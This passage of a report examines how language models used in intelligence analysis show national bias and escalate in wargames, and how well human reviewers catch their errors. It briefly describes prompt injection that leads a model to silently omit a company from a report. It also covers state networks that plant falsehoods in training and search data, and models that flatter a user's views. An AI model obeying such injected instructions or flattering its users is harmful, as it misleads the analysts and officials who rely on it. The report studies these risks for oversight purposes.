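Researchers measure such bias by giving a model the same scenario many times, swapping the countries, and comparing the answers. Suppose country A has seized a cargo ship from country B, and the model must say whether B should impose sanctions. It recommends sanctions in 62 per cent of 200 runs. The researcher then swaps the names and changes nothing else, so that B has seized A's ship and the model must say whether A should impose sanctions. The model now recommends them in 48 per cent of 200 runs, a gap of 14 percentage points.

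Some gap would appear by chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The standard error measures how large chance gaps usually are:

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points

The gap is about 2.8 standard errors. If the model treated both countries alike, a gap this large would appear in about one test in 200. With only 50 runs each way, the same percentages would be 1.4 standard errors apart, and chance would produce a gap that large in about one test in six.

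Running a scenario about a seized ship 200 times shows only how the model handles that scenario. A scenario about a border clash might produce the opposite gap, so good tests average over dozens or hundreds of scenarios. A researcher who tries 20 pairs of countries should also expect about one pair to show a gap of at least two standard errors by chance.

A model can treat two states differently without being biased. If state A has seized five ships in three years and state B has never seized one, harsher advice against A may be sound. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish two standards for an unbiased model. It can treat all states alike, as tests for racial bias usually require, or treat each state according to how it really behaves. They prefer the second standard for international relations and use states'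 votes in the UN Security Council as the baseline. Anyone writing a rule that requires neutral models, such as the US federal rules covered in a later section, has to choose between the same two standards.

Another approach is to compare rival countries with a control group. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used 5,600 pairs of prompts about war crimes and other violations of international law, swapping the aggressor and victim within each pair. Some pairs named countries in conflict or political tension, while the controls named invented countries or countries with no recent quarrel, such as France and Germany. A separate model scored each pair of answers from 0 to 15 for how unevenly they treated the two countries. All seven open models treated the rivals more unevenly than the controls, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. In some models, much of the unevenness came from refusing the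 task, or rejecting the scenario as false, for only one of the two countries.

### Advice to use force

Early research tested whether models escalate conflicts at all. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight nations for 14 days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now long out of date. The nations were also invented, so the study could not show whether models' advice differs from one real country to another.

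The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, and the company Scale AI tested seven models on scenarios involving real countries. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), they swapped the countries in 400 expert-written scenarios to produce 66,473 multiple-choice questions. When the only choice was whether to use force, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17 per cent of the time and a small Llama model about 45 per cent, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*.

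The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the small Llama model recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. Models were generally less likely to recommend that China or Russia intervene abroad, whether with troops, covert support or disaster relief. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, which covers eight models, adds France to the countries that received more forceful advice.

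A British official who asked one of these models for options would therefore have received more warlike advice than a Chinese official in the same position. An analyst who asked it what Beijing would do next might also have received too mild a forecast, but the benchmark tested only the models' advice, not their predictions.

A newer test produced a different order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 nuclear policy scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent when advising Pakistan and 10 per cent when advising the United States, the lowest rate of the nine nuclear-armed states. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and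 every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time.

The two benchmarks are consistent with each other, because a model may readily advise Washington to use conventional force but rarely advise a nuclear threat. Some of the differences between countries may be reasonable. Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a sample of answers that two experts read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

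Models escalated much more in long games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. GPT-5.2 crossed it in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

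The players could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, but no model ever chose one. Sanctions analysts often have to judge whether a government will give way, and a model asked to play that government may make a retreat look less likely than it is. But Payne's games had no human players, so the results do not show that models concede less often than real leaders.

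### Favour towards particular states

A model may also judge a proposal by who supports it. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two policies from 0 to 100: a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyberattacks. Only the named supporter changed. Each figure below is an average over 20 runs.

| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
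|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, when also asked for reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Russian support lowered Claude's score for the customs platform by only one point, but lowered its score for the cyber system by about 29. A human expert might also hesitate to share reports of cyberattacks through a system that Russia backs. But nobody asked the models to consider Russia's support, and a score alone does not show how much that support affected it. Asking a model for its reasons can also change the score, and doing so lowered DeepSeek's score for Russian-backed policies by 33 points.

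Choi and colleagues found a similar lean in four older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini. In one test, each model voted as a permanent member of the Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed. When voting as Western members, the models supported the drafts more than those members really had. In another test, the researchers falsely told the models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked who had cast it. The models mostly named Russia. This is weak evidence of bias, because Russia has used its veto more than any other member, so it is a sensible guess.

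Models show some bias towards the country where they were made when asked directly for their opinions. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored answers about US–China disputes from −2, the most pro-Chinese, to +2, the most pro-American. Five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and five American models +0.12. The gap between the two groups was 1.50 points on Taiwan but only 0.14 on the role of the dollar.

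On other tasks, the developer's country has been a poor predictor of a model's bias. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another. The models took sides when the user and the target came from opposite sides of the US–China rivalry, but not when they came from two neutral countries. American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction. In the nuclear benchmark, ERNIE chose nuclear options least often, at 8 per cent, and GLM most often, at 23 per cent, though both models are Chinese. An agency therefore has to test a model on the task the model will do.

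Part of the bias comes from decisions developers make in post-training, the stage after initial training when they teach a model to follow instructions. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tested seven small open models before and after post-training, asking them which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China before post-training, but afterwards the odds that it would side with China were about 18 to 1.

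Six of the seven models shifted towards their developer's country or its side of the rivalry, though a six-to-one split could easily occur by chance. Only Qwen ended up clearly pro-Chinese. The untrained versions may have had leanings that a multiple-choice test did not reveal.

In economic analysis, models can be biased against poor countries. *From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini, when describing the same trend in a chart, used phrases such as "persistent economic instability" for poor countries like South Sudan but not for rich ones like Switzerland. An analyst who checked the draft's figures against the chart would find no mistake. Adding an encouraging sentence to the prompt made the description more balanced, so a small change in the prompt's wording can also change the bias.

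### The language of the question

The same model can give different answers in different languages. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (2023) introduced a test with questions about who owns each of 251 disputed territories, written in English and in the languages of the countries that claim it. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) examined the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, which six countries dispute. GPT-4o answered "Vietnam" in English, Malay, Tagalog and Vietnamese, and "PRC" in Chinese.

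The model's answer still varied when it was given retrieved documents. When the researchers gave it English documents with the Chinese question, the answer changed to Vietnam, although most of the documents took no side. When they gave it documents in the language of the question and asked for direct citations, the English answer changed from Vietnam to China. An analyst who saw only one of these answers, with its citations, would have had no reason to suspect that the model had also given different ones.

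Guey and colleagues tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of them gave more pro-Chinese answers in Mandarin than in English, by an average of 0.84 points on the four-point range. Portuguese moved the answers by only 0.12 points, so most of the effect was specific to Mandarin. Of the seven smaller models Bladon and Bent tested, five became more pro-Chinese in Chinese, which is not enough to rule out chance.

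One likely cause of bias is the text models are trained on. Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026) and concluded that governments' control of the media already influences models through their training data. Where a government controls the press, more of the text in the national language repeats its views. Accordingly, models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English.

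A model can lean differently in different languages, which affects agents that work across them. An agent may receive a question in English, search and summarise in Mandarin, and draft in English again, so the analyst may not realise that the model did part of its reasoning in Mandarin. She can test for a difference by running the question in both languages and comparing the judgments.

### State narratives in Chinese models

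Some Chinese models repeat official claims more often than American ones do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched such narratives 5 per cent of the time in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, whose answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. The figures for Spanish and Arabic were very low.

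The difference is fourfold, but on these figures about 19 in 20 of V3.1's English answers to politically sensitive questions did not match the Chinese narratives. NIST is part of a government that competes with China. It tested only for Chinese narratives, so its figures do not show how often American models repeat the US government's.

Censorship can also take the form of refusing to take a side. In Guey and colleagues' test, ByteDance's Seed model declined to take a side in 80 per cent of answers about the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, but in only 27 per cent of answers about trade. A person would notice a refusal, but a coordinating agent that merges several models' answers might leave it out, making the remaining answers look complete.

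These findings matter outside China because anyone can download many Chinese models and build them into a product. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. An analyst may therefore use one unknowingly through a contractor's translation or search tool.

### Plentiful and planted sources

A model can be biased without anyone intending it. Models learn more about subjects that people have written a lot about. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that the models it tested, most of them now old, generally handled facts about countries better in Western languages than in others. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, argues that the balance of coverage in a language also shapes what a model treats as normal behaviour for a state.

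Retrieval can reproduce the imbalance. Suppose a state news agency has published 900 articles praising the harvest, and independent economists have published 30 that report a shortage. If an agent read ten of these articles at random, it would miss all 30 of the economists' articles about 72 per cent of the time, because (900/930)¹⁰ ≈ 0.72. Real search programs rank documents by how well they match the query, so an agent that searched for "harvest failure" would probably find the economists' articles, while one that searched for "harvest results" might not.

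A hostile government can create such an imbalance deliberately by setting up networks of websites that repeat the same falsehood in slightly different words, so that developers collect it as training text or agents find it in a search. This can work even if no people visit the sites. Waight and colleagues studied state media rather than these networks, but conclude that states now have a stronger reason to use the media to shape what models write.

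The problem persists in newer models. In a follow-up, Messing, who worked on the same study, gave models the first half of phrases from state-coordinated media. Current models completed the phrases at substantially higher rates than the models in the original research. This shows that the material is present in newer models but not how much it changes their answers, since a model can memorise a slogan without adopting its view.

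The prompt injections described earlier change the model's task rather than its evidence. A retrieved document might contain a hidden instruction to leave a certain company out of the report. The analyst might then receive a draft in which every statement is true but the company is missing. Models differ greatly in how well they resist such instructions. NIST found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions of this general kind, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

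Swapping the countries in test scenarios would often fail to expose planted material. A false story about one minister's bank account affects only questions about that minister, so a model could pass a test on 400 general scenarios and still repeat the story.

### Leading questions

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Suppose a minister who favours sanctions asks, "Am I right that sanctions will soon force them to negotiate?" A sycophantic model will give reasons to say yes, and would have given reasons to say no if the minister had doubted the policy. The result is politicised analysis, even though nobody ordered anyone to change a judgment. An experienced analyst might resist the leading question or point out that the minister asked it last week, but a model may do neither.

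Guey and colleagues developed a way to separate a model's tendency to agree with statements from its opinion. They presented a statement, such as the claim that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then its reverse. They scored every answer on a scale from pro-Chinese to pro-American.

| The model's answers | Score on the statement | Score on its reverse | Average, which shows opinion | Half the difference, which shows agreement |
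|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with both | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agrees with the statement and disagrees with its reverse | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Mistral Small and Qwen3.6 Plus had the same agreement score, 0.22, but Mistral's average opinion score was close to zero and Qwen's was −0.73. Asking each question in only one form could have made Mistral's tendency to agree look like a political view.

The method measures agreement with a statement rather than deference to a powerful person, so the pressure tests in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, described earlier, are more relevant to the minister's question. In those tests, even otherwise accurate models often gave in to the pressure.

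An official can also get the answer he wants by asking again. If a model supports his view in only 20 per cent of runs, the chance that at least one of five runs will support it is 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). Current models vary enough for this to matter. In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs of the same prompt gave the same answer for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, some runs chose a nuclear option and others did not. An official can keep one answer, delete the other four and present the one he kept as independent support, and a reader who sees only that answer cannot tell that the others existed.

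### Objections to the tests

Most of these studies made models choose from a short list, which analysts seldom do. To check whether this distorted their nuclear results, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about crises and 39 per cent of the others, then wrote their own proposals. Two experts compared these 40 proposals with the original options. For 28, at least one expert thought the proposal matched the same model's usual answer.

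Fixed options therefore seem to capture a model's general direction but omit the conditions it would attach, which are often what a policy analyst most needs. On arms control, all 14 of the models' own proposals were for conditional cooperation, which was not among the options. Abboud and colleagues scored written answers instead of using fixed options, and still found that models treated rival countries unevenly.

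Short questions are worse at predicting how far a model will escalate. Models in the nuclear benchmark almost never chose to use nuclear weapons, while the models in Payne's study used them in most of their games. The two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models, but the contrast is large enough that an agency should not use a questionnaire to predict how an agent will behave over 40 turns.

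Small changes to a prompt can change the result, as critics also point out, so any single percentage is unreliable. But some differences are larger than the effect of rewording. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by at most 8 points, while changing the country from the United States to North Korea raised it by 21. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only the opening sentence of their prompts, the answers became noticeably inconsistent. Exchanging the countries added a further 1.24 points of unevenness.

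Human analysts have national biases too, including mirror imaging. The studies of real countries described here had no human answers for comparison, so they cannot show whether a model is more biased than the analyst it assists. Payne cites a wargame about a US–China crisis in which Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those models are now old.

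Human biases may do less damage in a group because people err in different directions. Suppose ten analysts estimate the chance of a coup, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, independently and in either direction. Their average will typically be off by about 3 points. If all ten instead rely on a model that is off by 5 points in one direction, their average will be off by 5 points too. Real analysts who share a nationality, training and sources don't err independently either, so the advantage of a group is probably smaller than this example suggests.

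A model's bias is easier to measure than an analyst's, because an analyst who is asked the same question 200 times will remember her earlier answers. To compare the two, an agency could give half its analysts one version of a scenario and the other half the same scenario with the countries swapped, then give the model both versions. This would show whether the model or the analysts are more biased, and whether they are biased in the same direction.

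## Does human review catch a model's mistakes?

Officials who want models to help with analysis usually say that a person will check the result. Nobody seems to have published how many mistakes intelligence analysts catch when they review a model's draft. The evidence comes from experiments on the general public, soldiers and a small number of national security professionals. Participants accepted some wrong advice from machines but also ignored good advice, and the professionals seemed more likely than the public to ignore good advice.

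### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to act on a system's mistake, which researchers call an error of commission. The officers who repeated Copilot's invented football match in the West Midlands case made this error. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives a fatal example from 2003, when faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The crews' organisation had habitually defaulted to the automated settings.

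The other form is an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose an agent checks a shipping firm's owners against a sanctions list, fails to match one shareholder's name, and leaves that shareholder out of its draft. The analyst reads the draft, finds every sentence correct and approves it. Omissions are especially hard to catch because there is no faulty sentence to question. To notice one, the analyst would have to know what a complete answer should contain, which may require repeating much of the search.

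### Measuring good reliance

A reviewer relies on a model well if she rarely accepts its wrong answers and rarely rejects its right ones. Either error rate is misleading by itself, because a reviewer can bring the first to zero by deleting every claim in a draft, or the second to zero by approving every claim, without checking any claims.

Suppose a draft contains 200 claims, of which 3 per cent are wrong (all the rates in this example are invented). The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the six wrong claims, so an average of 2.4 reach the minister. The agency then buys a better model that gets only 1 per cent of claims wrong. After several weeks of nearly faultless drafts, the reviewer reads less carefully and catches only 20 per cent of the errors. The table compares the result with what would have happened if she had stayed as careful as before.

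| | Older model | Better model, same care | Better model, less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims in the draft | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of wrong claims she catches | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Wrong claims that reach the minister | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of right claims she rejects | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| Right claims she rejects | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The better model makes a third as many mistakes, but the minister still receives two-thirds as many as before. A smaller improvement in the model could leave the minister with more mistakes than before. If the model got 2 per cent of claims wrong and the reviewer caught 20 per cent of those errors, 3.2 errors would reach the minister in every 200 claims.

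It is understandable that the reviewer becomes less careful with the better model. She found about one error in every 56 claims from the older model. With the better one, she would find about one in every 167 even if she stayed equally careful, and roughly nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken. She may reasonably conclude that objecting is a waste of time, although the draft's most important claim could be among the few remaining errors.

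Research on older kinds of automation supports the idea that people watch a system less closely when it is accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agency would have to measure how much less often its own reviewers catch mistakes as a model becomes more accurate.

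### Experiments on the general public

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They then received advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

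People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that people learn its limits as they gain more. But these rates include changes to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they don't measure how often the advice led to mistakes. Few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both of the study's quiz questions on it correctly.

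Whether reviewers correct a mistake also depends on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. In an intelligence agency, an analyst can approve a sentence with one click but may have to request a file from another office to disprove it.

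Studies of the public may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. When studies did find automation bias in such experts, the evidence was much weaker.

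### Experiments on soldiers and professionals

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. The cadets also changed their answers more often when told that the AI had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public's rates barely differed between the two conditions.

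The researchers think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and most of the public sample came from outside the United States. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had to notice something the adviser had failed to mention.

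The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the trials it counted. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the count seems to include rounds in which the person had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. For the public, it rests on 1,592 trials, which is close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent ≈ 1,580). The rates for following wrong advice may be too low for the same reason, since someone who has already made that mistake cannot switch to it.

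*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real military system that recommends targets. The study ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The study found no evidence of automation bias.

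That comparison measures whom the participants trusted more, but not how many wrong targets they would have caught. People may also be more careful about a strike that could kill civilians than about a paragraph on a foreign budget. Shereshevsky himself urges caution about a single study.

Giving participants more detailed information removed the gap in trust between the AI system and the human officers. This is an improvement only if the AI is right, because a convincing explanation can also make people accept a wrong answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other research in which they reduced it because checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. If a sentence about a company's owner links to the right page of the register, a reviewer can check it much more easily than she could research it from scratch. Checking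 a judgment about what a foreign leader intends saves her much less work, because she has to weigh the same evidence again.

Professionals may also be poor judges of how much they rely on a system. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports experiments conducted during a fellowship at the US National Intelligence University. Participants said they relied on the AI more when it explained its recommendations more fully, but their decisions showed that they did not. An agency that surveys its analysts about their trust in a model may therefore learn little about how often they follow it.

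### The cost of ignoring good advice

Warnings about automation bias can encourage the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's output even though it is more reliable than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

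Experts may be especially prone to giving an algorithm's advice too little weight. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Participants made four estimates, including the chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyberattack before the end of 2016, and could revise them after receiving advice. The professionals gave less weight than the public to advice they believed came from an algorithm, and this made their estimates less accurate. Four questions are a narrow basis for this conclusion, and the study predates modern language models.

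People may sometimes ignore an AI system entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations that required decisions about lethal force, and concluded that people shown an AI system's data do not necessarily consider it. If its analysts behaved this way, an agency could pay for an accurate model and gain nothing.

The best direct evidence that a language model can help with intelligence work comes from a German study, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025). In it, 29 soldiers, most or all of them on a master's course in intelligence, had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria using the same 50 news articles. Fourteen could use a tool, based largely on a language model, that answered questions with sources and summarised articles. The other 15 had only a keyword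 search.

The soldiers with the AI tool scored an average of 18.2 points and those without it scored 11.5, measured against the answers of seven experienced analysts who had no time limit. The soldiers with the tool also gave probability estimates closer to the analysts'. Their advantage was largest on questions with short factual answers, such as how many people were injured, and there was no clear advantage on questions that required longer arguments. Their assessments were better than the other group's, but they were no more confident in them.

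The sample was small, and one of the researchers worked for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. The researchers also didn't plant errors in the tool's answers, so the experiment shows what the soldiers would have lost by ignoring the tool, but not whether they would have noticed its mistakes. Few of the other studies directly measured whether people notice a tool's mistakes, as the table shows.

| Study | Who took part | Task | Did it measure whether people caught wrong advice? |
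|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | General public | Identify aircraft | No, its main results count changes of answer |
| Experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2,784 people, occupations not given | Label data | Yes |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | Identify aircraft | Yes |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | No, it compared trust in AI and in people |
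| Logg and colleagues | National security professionals and the public | Make estimates and forecasts | No, it measured the weight people gave to advice |
| Nitzl and colleagues | Soldiers studying intelligence | Answer questions from news articles | No, it compared work with and without AI |

None of these experiments asked serving analysts to find known errors in a model's written assessment. That task differs from identifying aircraft as friendly or hostile, because a paragraph may combine several true claims with one that is half right. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the complexity of language models' text as one reason over-reliance on them is hard to measure.

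The SmartBook study hints at how such a test might turn out. The analyst who edited its summaries removed very little, although an automated check found that many citations did not fully support their sentences. The check may have been too strict, or the analyst may have left unsupported sentences in place.

### Influence before the draft is written

The intelligence researcher Debora Pfaff argues in a June 2026 article that generative AI influences how analysts think. If so, a reviewer who caught every false claim might still be too late to prevent that influence. She points out that earlier technology, such as better sensors and faster computers, mostly changed the information analysts received, while people still did the reasoning. A language model also proposes hypotheses, summarises the evidence and builds the story that connects it. Pfaff compares it to a colleague who influences a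 conclusion by deciding how the group frames the problem, but a model can do this at every stage and for every analyst in the agency.

Suppose an analyst is assessing whether a coalition will survive its budget vote, and she asks a model for an outline before reading any reporting. The outline divides the question into party discipline, seat numbers and fuel subsidies. She researches all three thoroughly and her reviewer confirms every fact, but neither considers that the prime minister might postpone the vote. The model made no false statement for the reviewer to correct.

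Pfaff's argument is not based on an experiment, but some evidence supports it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot shifted both the opinions in their text and their own opinions towards its suggestions. A writer whose view has changed in this way cannot independently check the model, because she now agrees with it.

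However, outside influences shaped analysts' thinking before language models too. An analyst might have taken her outline from last year's assessment or from a manager with strong views. A good reviewer can also question how a draft frames the problem, and ICD 203's requirement to consider alternatives gives her a reason to. Pfaff's argument is strongest when the reviewer and the analyst use the same model, since it may suggest the same three topics to both.

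*Judgment Under Tempo* (Edmondson, 2026), by a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital systems reward speed and easily readable products, which gradually makes it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to hold back when the evidence is thin. Nobody intends this effect, and it rarely causes an immediate error. For example, if a manager's screen shows how many drafts each analyst has finished, someone who spends a day investigating an informant's motives will look slow, and her caution may never show up as a success.

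Edmondson writes about digital systems in general, and his essay presents an argument rather than measurements. But older research supports part of it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review of automation in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about. If an agency uses the time a model saves to demand more drafts from each analyst, it may overload analysts and make their review less reliable.

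### Loss of skill among junior analysts

Review also depends on people who know enough to recognise a mistake. Today's senior reviewers learned by reading raw reports, writing poor drafts and having colleagues criticise them. If models take over the reading and first drafts, junior analysts may not gain the same experience. In the earlier example, if new reviewers caught 40 per cent of the older model's errors instead of 60 per cent, they would miss 3.6 errors instead of 2.4.

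Some evidence supports the first step in this argument. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on people doing knowledge work with a language model. Fluent help made them feel that they understood the subject well but produced the least actual learning. Those people were not described as intelligence analysts, and the result does not show what happens over a career. The German soldiers scored higher with the tool, but nobody tested them afterwards without it, so they may have learned more about the gas attack or only found the answers faster.

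Pfaff warns that writing with AI may reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts learn to think and judge, but she cites no measurement of this. None of the studies described here followed analysts long enough to show whether those who use models become worse at working without them.

A model could also help junior analysts learn. In Intel at the Edge's *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, the CIA veterans Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost discussed using models for training and feedback, as well as the risk that they erode critical thinking. A junior analyst who writes her own draft and then asks a model to criticise it gets practice that a busy mentor might not have time to provide, but she gets less practice if she asks the model to write the draft.

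An agency could find out which effect is larger by randomly assigning new analysts to get a model either on their first day or after a year. At the end of that year, both groups would write one assessment without a model and look for planted errors in another. The agency would need to start soon, because a comparison group will be hard to form once every recruit has used a language model throughout school and university.

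## Who is accountable when an analyst relied on a model?

If a reviewer misses a false claim in a model's draft, an official may act on it and freeze an innocent person's bank account. Intelligence work already involves delegation, as Martin describes, but a government can question, discipline or dismiss an analyst who does delegated work badly. It can't do this to a model, so it has to set rules for which people are accountable for the mistake. The United States has published more detailed rules on this for its intelligence agencies than its main allies have, but in June 2026 it repealed a memorandum that some of those rules depend on.

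### What ICD 505 requires

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps intelligence personnel "responsible and accountable" for analysis and decisions that draw on AI. They must also be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace a model's findings "when appropriate", but the directive doesn't specify who decides when it is appropriate. An analyst with an hour to finish a draft is allowed to reject a model's finding that two records describe the same man, but she may not have time to check whether the finding is correct.

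Agencies must tell recipients when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may omit the notice to protect operations, sources and methods, or security. The directive does not define "substantially". A paragraph written by a model clearly qualifies, but a report that an analyst researched herself from a model's outline might not.

Each agency needs a process for identifying who is accountable for wrong outputs and correcting the problem. The agency must test its AI for unexpected changes, audit it periodically and tell users how to report poor performance. It must also record every model in a shared registry and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. The agency must let its own staff check the audit results but doesn't have to share them with anyone else, so these rules give outsiders no way to learn how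 often a model misled anyone.

Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that no agency has modified. The notice and audit rules therefore do not cover an analyst who asks a free chatbot an unclassified question, although ICD 203 and ICD 206 still govern what she writes afterwards.

### NSPM-11 and the repeal of NSM-25

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is meant to speed up the use of AI in national security. Its accountability pillar makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for lawful use, and lists obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties. An agency head could meet all of these obligations and still send the president a false assessment, so ICD 505 remains the more important text for analytic errors.

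NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias", but does not define the term. It also does not specify whether a neutral model should treat all states alike or judge each by its conduct. Officials could therefore disagree about whether a model is biased if it rates Russia as more likely than France to break a ceasefire. ICD 505 is more specific. It prohibits unlawful discrimination, directs agencies to reduce unintended bias, and leaves analytic bias to ICD 203.

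As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including its ban on ideological bias. A company could lose business because officials dislike what its model writes about a favoured policy, even if the model is right.

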